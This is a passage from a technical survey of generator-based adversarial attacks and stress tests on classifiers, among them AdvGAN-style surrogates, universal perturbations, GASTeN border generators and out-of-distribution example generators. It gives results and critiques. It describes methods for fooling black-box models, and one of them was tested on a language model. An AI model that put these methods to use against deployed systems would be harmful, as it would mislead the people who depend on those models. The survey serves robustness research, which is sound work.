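Training a generator against a surrogate for the black-box classifier often failed. A surrogate can agree with the black box on ordinary images and still disagree on the altered images that a generator produces. Training makes the problem worse because it steers the generator towards whatever makes the surrogate err, including flaws that the black box does not share.

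Their solution was to keep retraining the surrogate on the generator's own outputs. Each round has two steps:

1. Hold the surrogate fixed, and update the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Hold the generator fixed, and send its altered images to the black box. Update the surrogate to match the black box's outputs on these images as well as on the originals.

If the generator finds a flaw that only the surrogate has, the second step reveals the disagreement and trains the flaw away. The generator then has to find something else. The effect on the success rate was large:

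| Black-box target | Fixed surrogate | Retrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Retraining helped least against model C, which had the same architecture as the surrogate. So a fixed surrogate can be good enough when the attacker guesses the target's design, but it was much weaker in the rest of the table.

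Xiao and colleagues present this as a black-box attack that does not depend on transfer, but the generator still learns only from the surrogate's gradients, and its success must still carry over to the black box. However, training keeps correcting the surrogate on exactly the inputs where it needs to agree with the black box. This requires the attacker to query the black box throughout training and see its outputs. An attacker who can collect outputs only once, before the attack begins, can use only a fixed surrogate.

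### One perturbation for every image

Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks drifted towards adding the same change to every image. Other researchers have deliberately sought universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that make a classifier err on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such patterns by going through a set of images and adding up the perturbations needed to make the classifier err on each one. Poursaeed and colleagues later trained a generator to output the pattern instead.

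Their generator receives one fixed array of random numbers and turns it into a perturbation, which training adds to many different images. To make a perturbation tailored to each image, they feed the image itself to the generator in place of the random array. The rest of the procedure is the same in both cases, including a rule that keeps the perturbation within its budget ε:

perturbation = G · min(1, ε / ‖G‖)

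Here G is the generator's raw output and ‖G‖ is its size. If the budget is 10 and the largest change to any pixel is 25, the rule multiplies the whole pattern by 0.4. If the largest change is already below 10, the pattern stays as it is. Poursaeed and colleagues point out that Baluja and Fischer's method has no such fixed bound. A similarity weight penalizes large changes but does not rule them out, whereas scaling keeps changes within the budget both during and after training.

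For targeted attacks, the loss is the logarithm of the usual classification loss with the chosen label in place of the true one. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues either rewarded a high loss on the true label or aimed for the class to which the target classifier gave the lowest probability. The two methods worked about equally well.

The following results are for ImageNet classifiers, with an L∞ budget of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The untargeted rates count every image whose label changed.

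| Attack | Target model | One perturbation for all images | One perturbation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, average over ten labels | Inception-v3 | 52.0% | 89.1% |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Untargeted | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Untargeted | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |

Tailoring the perturbation to the image helped greatly when the attacker needed one particular label. When any wrong label would do, it helped much less on VGG-19, and on VGG-16 the fixed pattern did slightly better. A generator that receives the image could in principle ignore it and output the fixed pattern, so the VGG-16 generator's training must have stopped short of the best solution. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their untargeted per-image generators converged to simple patterns that worked for most images, much as Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks had.

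The fixed patterns often contained recognisable shapes. An untargeted one had something like a bird in a corner, and the targeted ones had features of the chosen class. A single pattern targeting "soccer ball" made the classifier assign that label to 74.1% of the 50,000 test images.

The generator took 0.28 milliseconds to produce a perturbation for a single image. A fixed pattern requires even less computation per image, because after training the attacker can discard the generator and simply add the stored pattern to each new image. Fixed patterns found with the generator fooled the classifier more often than those from the earlier step-by-step method in four of the five comparisons on the same classifier and budget. The exception was ResNet-152, where the generator's pattern succeeded on 79.5% of images and the earlier method's on 88.5%.

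### Many perturbations from one generator

A single universal perturbation reveals one weakness in a classifier, but a defender who wants to repair it needs to know about others too. Repeating the search may not find them. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues note in *NAG* that earlier methods produce very similar perturbations across runs, even with a different starting point or order of images. They trained a generator to output many different universal perturbations.

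The design looks like a GAN in which the frozen target model has taken the discriminator's place. The generator turns a latent code of ten random numbers into a perturbation, with no pixel changing by more than 10. Its loss adds two terms, with equal weight:

- The fooling term is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the target still gives to its original label after the perturbation. If p is 0.9 the term is about 2.3, and if p is 0.1 it is about 0.1.
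- The diversity term compares what two different perturbations do to the same image. It is lower when the target's two lists of probabilities are further apart.

With the fooling term alone, the generator could map every latent code to the same effective pattern. The diversity term discourages this, but it measures variety in the target's outputs, not in the patterns. It gives no reward for two perturbations that look quite different if both make the target output "jigsaw puzzle".

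Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers. The average share of test images whose label changed ranged from 77.6% for VGG-16 to 96.4% for CaffeNet. The generators also produced more varied wrong answers than the step-by-step method did. On one classifier, 257 of the 1,000 labels accounted for 95% of the answers, up from 173.

They also took two latent codes and generated perturbations from ten points along the line between them. The patterns changed gradually along the line, and each changed the classifier's label for 87–88% of test images. At least along that line, effective perturbations form a continuous range rather than a few isolated patterns.

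The perturbations for ResNet-152 changed 61.5% of labels when the generator was trained on 1,000 images, and 91.2% when it was trained on 50,000. A universal perturbation has to work on images the generator never saw, and a small training set gives the generator little to generalise from.

Mopuri and colleagues describe their generator as modelling the distribution of adversarial perturbations. This is true in a looser sense than for an ordinary GAN, which is trained on real images. Their generator has no real perturbations as training examples, so nothing in the loss ensures that it finds every kind of perturbation or produces each kind in the right proportion. It learns to produce a variety of perturbations that fool the classifier.

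*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes a later, related method in which the variation in perturbations depends on the input. The attacker takes an example and its label, and outputs an average perturbation and the amount of random variation around it. Repeated draws therefore give different perturbations for the same example.

### How much of the network is needed

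The attackers of 2017 and 2018 were built against classifiers of that period, so their success rates are now mostly of historical interest, but their basic design is still in use. In *AIM* (2025), for instance, a generator alters an image in one forward pass, but it also receives a second image that guides the changes towards the chosen class. Much of this newer work aims to fool models that the attacker was not trained against. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that success on such models varies widely.

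Some research has moved towards much simpler attackers. Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet networks had between 3.4 million and 233.7 million weights. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) replaced the network with a filter of nine weights for each colour channel. The filter changes each pixel by a weighted sum of that pixel and its eight neighbours, using the same nine weights everywhere in the image. Gradient descent through a frozen classifier sets the weights, with a penalty on large ones.

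These filters changed the label of 30–80% of images, depending on the classifier. Against VGG-13, a filter trained on only 100 images succeeded 56% of the time, twice as often as a standard, untrained edge-detecting filter. Most of these results, however, allow rather large changes. The root-mean-square change to a pixel is about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, while Poursaeed and colleagues and Mopuri and colleagues let no pixel change by more than 10. When Warnecke and Rieck reduced the typical change to about 8, a slightly larger filter made ResNet-50 choose the label "window screen" for 39% of the images that fooled it.

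Warnecke and Rieck acknowledge that a filter cannot compete with attacks that optimise each image. They offer it as a lower bound, showing what an attacker can achieve with a very simple method. A generator with millions of weights should do clearly better than the filter to be worth training, and a fair comparison would have to give both the same budget.

### A generator for time series

Neither gradient attacks nor attacker models require the input to be a picture. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, attack classifiers of time series, sequences of measurements such as a record of electricity use. Their tasks have only two classes, so the attacker's goal is simply the opposite label. The perturbation is:

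δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function keeps the generator's outputs between −1 and 1, so no measurement can change by more than the budget ε. After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, which moves every measurement by the full ε. They cannot use the sign function during training because it is flat almost everywhere and would give the generator no gradient.

An iterative version applies the generator repeatedly, each time to its previous output, and gives each step an equal share of the budget. Training starts with three steps and adds one after each pass through the data, but computes gradients through only the last three steps to save memory.

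Baronov and colleagues compared both versions with the fast gradient sign method and with a ten-step version of it that closely resembles projected gradient descent. Three datasets and three kinds of classifier gave nine cases. The table summarises the share of labels that each attack changed:

| Attack | Average over nine cases | Lowest | Cases in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 47.5% | 6.4% | 0 |
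| Ten gradient steps | 79.9% | 11.3% | 6 |
| GENADA, one pass | 70.8% | 18.5% | 2 |
| GENADA, iterative | 73.7% | 53.0% | 1 |

Once trained, both versions of GENADA generated perturbations faster than the gradient attacks, and both were much stronger on average than a single gradient step. The ten-step gradient attack was still the strongest in most cases, even though the comparison favours GENADA by using the best result from several generator designs in each case. The iterative version was the strongest in only one case, where the ten-step attack changed just 11.3% of labels, less than a third as many as a single step. The ten-step attack had probably gone wrong there, since a stronger attack should not do so much worse than a weaker one.

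Baronov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the generator's average result can fall below that of the best possible perturbation. The proof assumes that the generator can approximate the best perturbation for every input arbitrarily closely. This is a strong assumption for a network trained on as few as 50 sequences, as in one of the three datasets.

A third version needs the target classifier only at the start, to compute gradients. Baronov and colleagues run the ten-step attack once on the training data, store the perturbations, and train a generator to copy them. On the largest dataset, with 613 training sequences, the best generators nearly matched the original attack, and one design surpassed it against two of the three classifiers, which only an imperfect copy can do. On the dataset with 50 training sequences, the weaker generators fell well short.

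### Predicting the gradient instead of the input

A trained model can also speed up an attack without producing the altered input. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model to predict the gradient used by the fast gradient sign method from the target's internal activity as it processes the input. This avoids the backward pass through the target, which is usually the slow part of the attack. In one test on a language model, successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

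That exchange is worthwhile for someone who wants a large supply of adversarial examples for training, even after they discard the failures. But someone who wants to know how often a classifier can be made to err would underestimate the rate. Ciosek and colleagues also count training time, which most speed comparisons for generators leave out. In one of their experiments, the predictor had to be used on between 1,280 and 2,113 examples before it saved any time overall.

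## Training a generator to produce inputs on the decision border

An attacker that alters an existing image normally tries to move it across the decision border. Researchers have also trained generators to produce images on the border itself, where the target model scores two classes equally. These generators start from a latent code, not an existing image, so there is no perturbation budget, and a GAN's discriminator keeps their output realistic.

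Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *GASTeN*, introduced a generator of this kind to show developers what lies between two classes for a particular classifier. The name stands for generative adversarial stress test networks. The method applies to classifiers with two classes, such as 5s and 3s, whose single output p is the probability of one of them. Training has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary GAN on real images of the two classes, without the target model.
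2. Add the frozen target model and continue training, with an extra term in the generator's loss.

generator's loss = GAN loss + α · |p − 0.5|

The extra term, |p − 0.5|, is the confusion distance. It is 0 when the image lies on the decision border and 0.5 when the target assigns either class a probability of 1. The weight α sets how much closeness to the border matters compared with realism.

These two aims conflict. The discriminator learns from real images, most of which are clear 5s or clear 3s, so a digit halfway between them is easy to recognise as generated. The confusion distance is lowest for these digits. Cunha and colleagues report that their generator produced realistic images closer to the border than the real ones, and that some confused people. They also found it hard to get both properties in the same image.

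### Measuring closeness and realism

The average confusion distance is the mean of |p − 0.5| over a set of generated images. Very different sets can have the same average. A value of 0.2 could mean that every image receives an output of 0.7, or that 60% of the images lie exactly on the border and the target is certain about the other 40%.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. An ImageNet classifier from the Inception family first turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. The FID then compares the two sets by the means of their features, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which record how much the features vary and how they vary together:

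FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Generated images with a mean of 13 and the same standard deviation score 3² = 9. Generated images with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 also score 9. The FID rises both when the generated images differ from the real ones on average and when they vary too little.

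Lower is better for both measures, but a generator that succeeds at the border will probably have a somewhat worse FID, because the real images used for comparison are mostly clear digits. A set of digits halfway between 5 and 3 would differ from them even if people had written every one. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of image quality don't account for ambiguity.

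### A Gaussian loss

Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2*, changed both the networks and the loss. They restored convolutional layers that GASTeN had replaced with linear ones, and they replaced the confusion distance with a Gaussian loss:

L = ½ log σ² + (p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)

The variance σ² is a fixed setting. With a variance of 0.01, the loss is 5.70 for an output of 0.9 and −1.80 for an output of 0.6. The lowest possible loss is −2.30, at an output of exactly 0.5, so a negative loss has no special meaning.

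The generator learns from the slope of the loss, not from its value. To change p, it has to change the target's raw score s, which the target converts into a probability by p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). This curve is almost flat when p is near 0 or 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is therefore the slope with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p):

| Target's output p | Gaussian loss | Slope with respect to p | Slope with respect to the raw score |
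|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.80 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.70 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.70 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 10.15 | 49.9 | 0.05 |

An image with an output of 0.999 has the highest loss in the table but gives the generator a gradient only about one seventieth as large as an image at 0.9 does. This is a problem because the second stage of training starts with a generator that produces ordinary-looking digits, and a good classifier is very confident about most of those. The original confusion distance has the same weakness, with a slope of 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999 before multiplying by α. AdvGAN's margin loss avoids it by comparing raw scores.

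Teixeira and colleagues consider the adjustable variance the main advantage of the new loss, but it adds no control that α did not already give. Because σ² is fixed, ½ log σ² is a constant and has no effect on training. What remains is the squared distance from 0.5, multiplied by α/(2σ²), so halving the variance does exactly what doubling α would do. (As *GASTeNv2* prints the formula, α multiplies only the constant. The AmbiGAN paper adds the missing brackets.)

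The variance also does not determine how the outputs spread around 0.5. The loss is lowest when every output is exactly 0.5, and the actual spread depends on how strongly the GAN loss counteracts it. Teixeira and colleagues chose a variance of 0.01 because a Gaussian with that variance has 68% of its values between 0.4 and 0.6. At a variance of 0.005, a Gaussian would have about 84% of its values in that range, but the generators they trained with that setting on 5s and 3s placed between 51% and 66% of their images there.

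### More borderline images, less like the real ones

Teixeira and colleagues tested the old and new versions against three small classifiers of 5s and 3s, with accuracies from 91.9% to 96.3%. For each version they kept the settings that gave the lowest average confusion distance. The results for the largest classifier were:

| Version | Average confusion distance | FID | Images with outputs from 0.4 to 0.6, out of 10,000 |
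|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks, confusion distance | 0.331 | 13.5 | 1,579 |
| Updated networks, confusion distance | 0.127 | 26.7 | 4,595 |
| Updated networks, Gaussian loss | 0.110 | 34.6 | 5,074 |

The final version produced more than three times as many borderline images as the original, but its FID, where lower is better, was about two and a half times as high. The change of networks accounts for about nine tenths of the fall in confusion distance. The Gaussian loss reduced the distance a little more and raised FID further.

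The tables in *GASTeNv2* show that the original version had the lowest FID scores, although the abstract says it had the "highest". Lower scores are better because they indicate more realistic images.

A higher yield of borderline images is not a decisive advantage, because a trained generator can produce images cheaply and its user can throw most of them away. What matters then is the quality of the images that remain. For the largest classifier, the original version left too few to calculate an FID, which requires at least 2,048 images. For the smallest classifier the comparison is possible, and it favours the original:

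| Version, against the smallest classifier | Borderline images out of 10,000 | FID of the borderline images |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks, confusion distance | 2,620 | 9.2 |
| Updated networks, confusion distance | 6,756 | 20.1 |
| Updated networks, Gaussian loss | 6,613 | 26.1 |

About 26,000 images from the original version would therefore include as many borderline images as 10,000 from the updated one, and they would be closer to real digits.

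Discarding images worked less well in a broader test of the original version. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) ran it on 15 combinations of classifier and data, drawn from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They generated 15,000 images for each and kept only those with an output between 0.4 and 0.6. On average, this removed 86% of the images and raised the FID by 250 points, compared with about 3 points for the smallest classifier in *GASTeNv2*. Part of the rise may come from small samples, which inflate the FID, and Gomes and colleagues also trained their generators for fewer passes through the data. Even so, a rise of 250 points suggests that many remaining images were not recognisable digits or clothes. For the least accurate of their classifiers, the generated images were realistic overall, but those near the border were not.

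The loss is the same for a good borderline image and a bad one if both receive 0.5. *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions* (Gomes, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier of 4s and 9s that gives 0.51 to a digit that looks partway between the two, 0.48 to a digit in a rare style of handwriting, and 0.53 to a blurred or noisy one. All three would count as successes for GASTeN, though only the first looks ambiguous. *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, a poster from the same group (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues), lists how to characterise what lies on the border as an open question.

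### Mode collapse

A GAN generator can suffer mode collapse, which means it produces nearly the same image whatever latent code it receives. This can happen because the generator's loss scores images one at a time. If one digit fools the discriminator, the generator can lower its loss by turning every latent code into that digit. The discriminator then learns to recognise that digit as fake, but the generator may respond by switching to another single digit instead of producing a variety.

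Adding a border term can encourage collapse. Few real digits lie near the border, so the term favours a narrow range of images, and it does not penalise repetition. A generator that always produced the same borderline digit could achieve a perfect average confusion distance of 0. The FID would reveal a complete collapse, because the generated images would have almost no variance, but it would not distinguish a partial collapse from a loss of realism.

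Teixeira and colleagues checked the generated images for signs of collapse. In the 36 runs comparing the original and updated networks on 7s and 1s, they found two collapses, both with the original networks and the highest weight, α = 30. None of the 36 matching runs on 5s and 3s collapsed. They conclude that the updated networks are more reliable, but across both digit pairs, the original networks collapsed in two of 36 runs and the updated ones in none of 36, a difference that could easily be chance.

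They also suggest that the variance setting of the Gaussian loss helps to avoid collapse. The loss itself does not discourage collapse, since it is just as low for 10,000 copies of one borderline digit as for 10,000 different ones. NAG, which generates universal perturbations, has a diversity term that rewards variety in the target's outputs, but this term would be of little use here because every output should be 0.5. A diversity term for GASTeN would have to compare the images themselves or the target's internal activations.

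### Fifty classifiers in place of one

An image on one classifier's border may reflect only a quirk of that classifier. AmbiGAN, a generator Teixeira and colleagues built for their work on overconfidence, keeps GASTeNv2's loss but replaces the target's output with the average output of 50 classifiers. The 50 differ in number of layers, layer sizes and starting weights, and each learned from a separate part of the training data. They stay frozen while the generator trains.

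Teixeira and colleagues trained the GAN for 100 passes through the data before adding the classifiers, and for 50 passes afterwards. Comparing the FID before and after the second stage gives the cost of moving to the border:

| Classes | FID before | FID after | Average confusion distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 and 8 | 3.2 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress and T-shirt | 11.8 | 34.0 | 0.06 |
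| Chest X-rays, pneumonia and normal | 17.3 | 18.6 | 0.08 |

None of the generators collapsed, though a separate diversity score fell slightly for clothing and X-rays. The FID hardly rose for the X-rays, perhaps because real X-rays already include many intermediate cases, so borderline ones do not stand out. Alternatively, the FID may not capture what matters in an X-ray, because its features come from a network trained on everyday photographs. Teixeira and colleagues say human labelling could help validate these images.

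The average confusion distance in the table uses the average output of the 50 classifiers, as the loss does, so neither can separate shared hesitation from confident disagreement. The following identity does:

average of (pᵢ − 0.5)² = (average output − 0.5)² + variance of the outputs

Here pᵢ is the output of classifier i. AmbiGAN's loss includes only the first term on the right. Calculating the Gaussian loss for each classifier and then averaging would also penalise the second. If 25 classifiers output 0.95 and the other 25 output 0.05, the penalty would be about 1 with a Gaussian variance of 0.1, the value Teixeira and colleagues used for their best generators.

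The classifiers are likely to disagree a good deal. MNIST has about 11,800 training images of 8s and 9s, so 50 equal, separate shares would contain fewer than 240 each. Classifiers trained on so little data probably place their borders in somewhat different positions. *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* describes a related experiment, in which a GAN produced images that change gradually from one digit to another. On the images that people found difficult, the predictions of less accurate models varied more between training runs. Even models with the same accuracy on ordinary test images behaved differently.

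Two larger classifiers outside the group of 50 gave outputs far from 0.5 on AmbiGAN's images, which Teixeira and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. But if the 50 mostly disagree with one another, the images may not be ambiguous, and a confident answer could be correct. Reporting the spread of the 50 outputs alongside their average would help show whether the images are ambiguous.

Ordinary data can contain two kinds of borderline input. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) separates cases where models disagree from cases that lie on a border the models agree about. All the ambiguous cases in a dataset of heart-failure patients were of the second kind, while a dataset from a gamma-ray telescope contained both.

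### Seeking the edge of the training data

GASTeN and AmbiGAN look for inputs between two classes. With a very similar loss, the generator of Lee and colleagues looks for inputs at the outer edge of the training data, where few examples of any class lie:

generator's loss = GAN loss + β · KL(uniform ‖ p)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the classifier's output probabilities are from an even spread over all the classes. For two classes it equals −½ log(4p(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's output. This is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.51 at 0.9 and 2.76 at 0.999. Its slope with respect to the raw score is p − 0.5, or about 0.4 at 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.999, so this generator still gets a strong training signal when the classifier is very confident, unlike GASTeN's generator.

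The main difference from GASTeN is that the classifier also learns. After each update of the discriminator and the generator, the classifier trains on real images with their labels and on generated images with equal probability for every class as the target.

An even output from an ordinary frozen classifier usually means that the input is near a border between classes. Lee and colleagues want their classifier to give an even output for any input outside the training data. If the classifier learns this, the second term of the generator's loss is near 0 anywhere outside the data, and only the GAN loss keeps the generated images near the data, so they should collect just outside it.

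Lee and colleagues chose the edge because the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover. They illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane, and trained a classifier to be undecided about 100 other points. When they drew those points from a large square, from −50 to 50 on each axis, the classifier remained overconfident near the clusters. When they drew them from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the classifier was confident only on the clusters and undecided everywhere else in the large square. They inferred that training near the edge can affect the whole space beyond it.

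The method also worked on photographs. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images, a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 14.0% of pictures of outdoor and indoor scenes after standard training and 39.1% after training with the method. For a classifier of photographed house numbers, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. Images from an ordinary GAN, without the extra term, often helped too, but less. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the flaws of any GAN, which produces some images unlike the training data even without that term.

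### Does the generator cover the edge?

Lee and colleagues also tested the generator on two clusters of points, and its outputs settled around the edges of the clusters. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that the classifier had already learned from points outside the clusters, so it could guide the generator to them. Nobody has such points in a real application, which is why the method needs a generator.

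Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without training the classifier first. After much tuning, the generator produced points close to the clusters, but the points lacked diversity and covered only part of the clusters' edges. This can happen because the loss rewards each point for being near an edge but does not reward the points together for covering the whole edge. The result is a milder form of mode collapse, and they expect it to be worse for images, where the edge has far more than two dimensions.

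Vernekar and colleagues also doubt that low confidence at the edge spreads outwards. Many networks use ReLU units, which make their scores piecewise linear. A straight line leading away from the data eventually stays within a single linear piece, where the gap between two scores usually keeps growing. If the gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 100 units and the confidence is above 99.99%. Pixel values are limited, so this argument does not apply directly to images. But in two-dimensional experiments, they found high confidence within the same finite square that Lee and colleagues had used, even though their own training points did surround the clusters.

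To fix this, Vernekar and colleagues add a "reject" class for generated inputs instead of training the classifier to spread its probability evenly. In the same experiment, a classifier with this class rejected the distant points correctly. Lee and colleagues had got worse results with a reject class, and Vernekar and colleagues attribute this to the generator's poor coverage. The choice of method matters mainly when the training points lie only at the edge, since both methods worked when the points came from the whole square.

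To cover the edge better, the same researchers replaced the GAN with an autoencoder. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, made two kinds of input:

- Real images with a small change in a direction that the autoencoder's decoder cannot produce. On MNIST, these changes mostly affected the background.
- Images decoded from latent codes at the edge of each class, beyond about 95% of the training examples. On MNIST, these mostly had changes to the digit itself.

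The starting images and latent codes vary, so the generated inputs vary too. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MNIST digits, the new method wrongly accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues. Vernekar and colleagues take this as evidence of better coverage. The result is suggestive, but they also added a reject class, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new inputs.

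### Seeking confident mistakes instead

Training a classifier to be undecided about an input has little effect if it is already undecided about that input. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, therefore reversed the generator's objective. Their generator produces inputs that are unlike the training data but that the classifier labels with confidence. The classifier then learns to be undecided about these inputs, so the generator has to find others.

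In the formula, the generator maximises both the GAN loss and the divergence from an even output, whereas Lee and colleagues minimise them. The discriminator's role also changes, as it now rewards the generator for images that are easy to tell from real ones instead of pushing it towards realistic images.

Sricharan and Srivastava trained both generators on handwritten characters. The generator of Lee and colleagues drew complete characters that resembled the real ones, while the new generator drew clear strokes that formed only part of a character. These fragments are useful training examples because they contain features that a classifier recognises but are not valid inputs.

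When trained on CIFAR-10, the reversed method also detected foreign images better than the method of Lee and colleagues, improving a standard detection score by about 12% on average across three sets of foreign images. However, Vernekar and colleagues point out that it still trains the classifier with the same kind of loss, so confidence can rise far from the data. The generator's loss also doesn't reward variety, although the classifier's repeated corrections should force the generator to keep changing its outputs.

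GASTeN's generator thus produces inputs that leave the classifier uncertain, while this one produces inputs on which the classifier is unjustifiably confident. Later work has used GANs for both purposes. Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann's *UQGAN* uses a GAN that can generate images of a requested class to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and Boundary Conditional GAN and TrustGAN use generated inputs to train the classifier.

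### More than two classes

A target output of 0.5 is enough to define the border only when there are two classes. With five dog breeds, an image could receive 0.5 for golden retriever while the other 0.5 is spread over four breeds. Gomes and colleagues therefore specify a whole list of desired probabilities, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) for the border between golden retriever and Labrador, and measure how far the classifier's output is from it:

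distance = 0.5 · log(0.5 / p₁) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two breeds. The distance is 0.11 when they are 0.48 and 0.42, and 0.52 when they are 0.10 and 0.88. Probability given to any other breed raises the distance because it leaves less for these two. With only two classes, the formula is the same as the second term in the loss of Lee and colleagues, so it also keeps a useful slope when the classifier is very confident.

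Photographs of dogs are much harder to generate than small grey digits, and a GAN would have to learn to generate them before it could learn anything about the border. Gomes and colleagues avoid this by using the distance to steer Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator.

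## Searching and steering ready-made image generators

A pretrained generator already makes realistic images, so the attacker only has to find outputs that the target model misclassifies or that lie near its decision boundary. Researchers have done this by blending classes, by searching or sampling latent codes, and by steering each image as it is generated. Most of these methods don't change the generator's weights.

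### Blending two classes

Many GANs take a class label and a latent code. The generator converts the label into a list of numbers, so it can also accept numbers partway between those of two classes. Gradually moving these numbers from one class to the other while keeping the latent code fixed produces a series of images with a similar layout but changing class features.

In *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, Dolezal and colleagues (2023) used this technique on microscope images of lung cancer. Their blended images showed tissue between two diagnoses, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

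Blending doesn't use the target model, so the midpoint of a blend may not lie on the target's decision border, but running the target on the series can locate the border. If its output rises from 0.02 at one end to 0.97 at the other, it must pass through 0.5 somewhere, and halving the interval ten times finds a crossing to within a thousandth of the series. Mimicry, a testing method from Weißl and colleagues, also looks for border cases by mixing classes inside a generator. Pathologists would have to judge whether a blend of two tumours looks like tissue that a patient could have.

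### Searching around an existing image

A search can also start from a real image and look for the nearest generated one that changes the target's answer. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, measured nearness between latent codes, not between pixels. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, and then a second network, the inverter, to find a latent code for any given image. Their search has four steps:

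1. Convert the image into its latent code.
2. Draw 5,000 random codes from a small range around it, generate an image from each, and send the images to the target.
3. If no answer changes, widen the range slightly and try again.
4. Once some answers change, keep the image whose code is closest to the original.

A faster version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it. Neither version needs gradients, so both work on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

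On 100 MNIST digits, the average distance to a changed answer was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.7% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also found that this distance tended to increase with accuracy across 80 classifiers, and they suggest using it to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available.

Fooling the more accurate classifier also took more noticeable changes. In a pilot study with 20 digits, people said that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against the neural network. Participants judged naturalness and closeness to the original, but were not asked which digit they saw. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small change in the code leaves the class unchanged.

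Some of their other results make this assumption doubtful. To change another classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or replaced a tree with a tower. If the new picture contains a tower, the classifier's new answer may be right.

### Fixing the class and searching over the code

A GAN that takes a label offers a more direct way to hold the class fixed. Song, Shu and colleagues, in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, tell the generator g to draw a source class s, and then adjust the latent code z until the target f outputs a different class t. They start from a random code z⁰ and use gradients to minimise:

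L = −log f(t | g(z, s)) + (λ₁/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

Here f(t | …) is the probability that the target gives to class t, and m is the number of entries in the code. The sum keeps the code near its starting point. If ε is 0.1, an entry that starts at 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without penalty, while moving it to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.2. Without this restriction, every search for a given class might end at the same image.

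The last term uses a second classifier, c, which was trained along with the GAN. It rewards images that c still assigns to the source class. Song and colleagues hope that c and the target make largely unrelated mistakes. However, the search can exploit c's mistakes as well as the target's. If the source is a 4 and the generator draws a clear 9, the loss is low when the target correctly classifies the image as a 9 and c misclassifies it as a 4, so the search would have found an error only in c.

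Song and colleagues therefore had five crowd workers label each resulting image. Workers could choose any class or say that none applied, and the majority vote set the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority label was correct 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with mathematical proofs that small perturbations cannot change certain answers. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the proofs guarantee that no perturbation attack can succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit against each classifier, which labelled every image as something other than the intended digit. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second.

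These percentages, reported as success rates, measure how often the generator drew the intended digit, counting only images chosen because the target classifier labeled them as a different digit. They don't measure how often the classifier errs on images in general.

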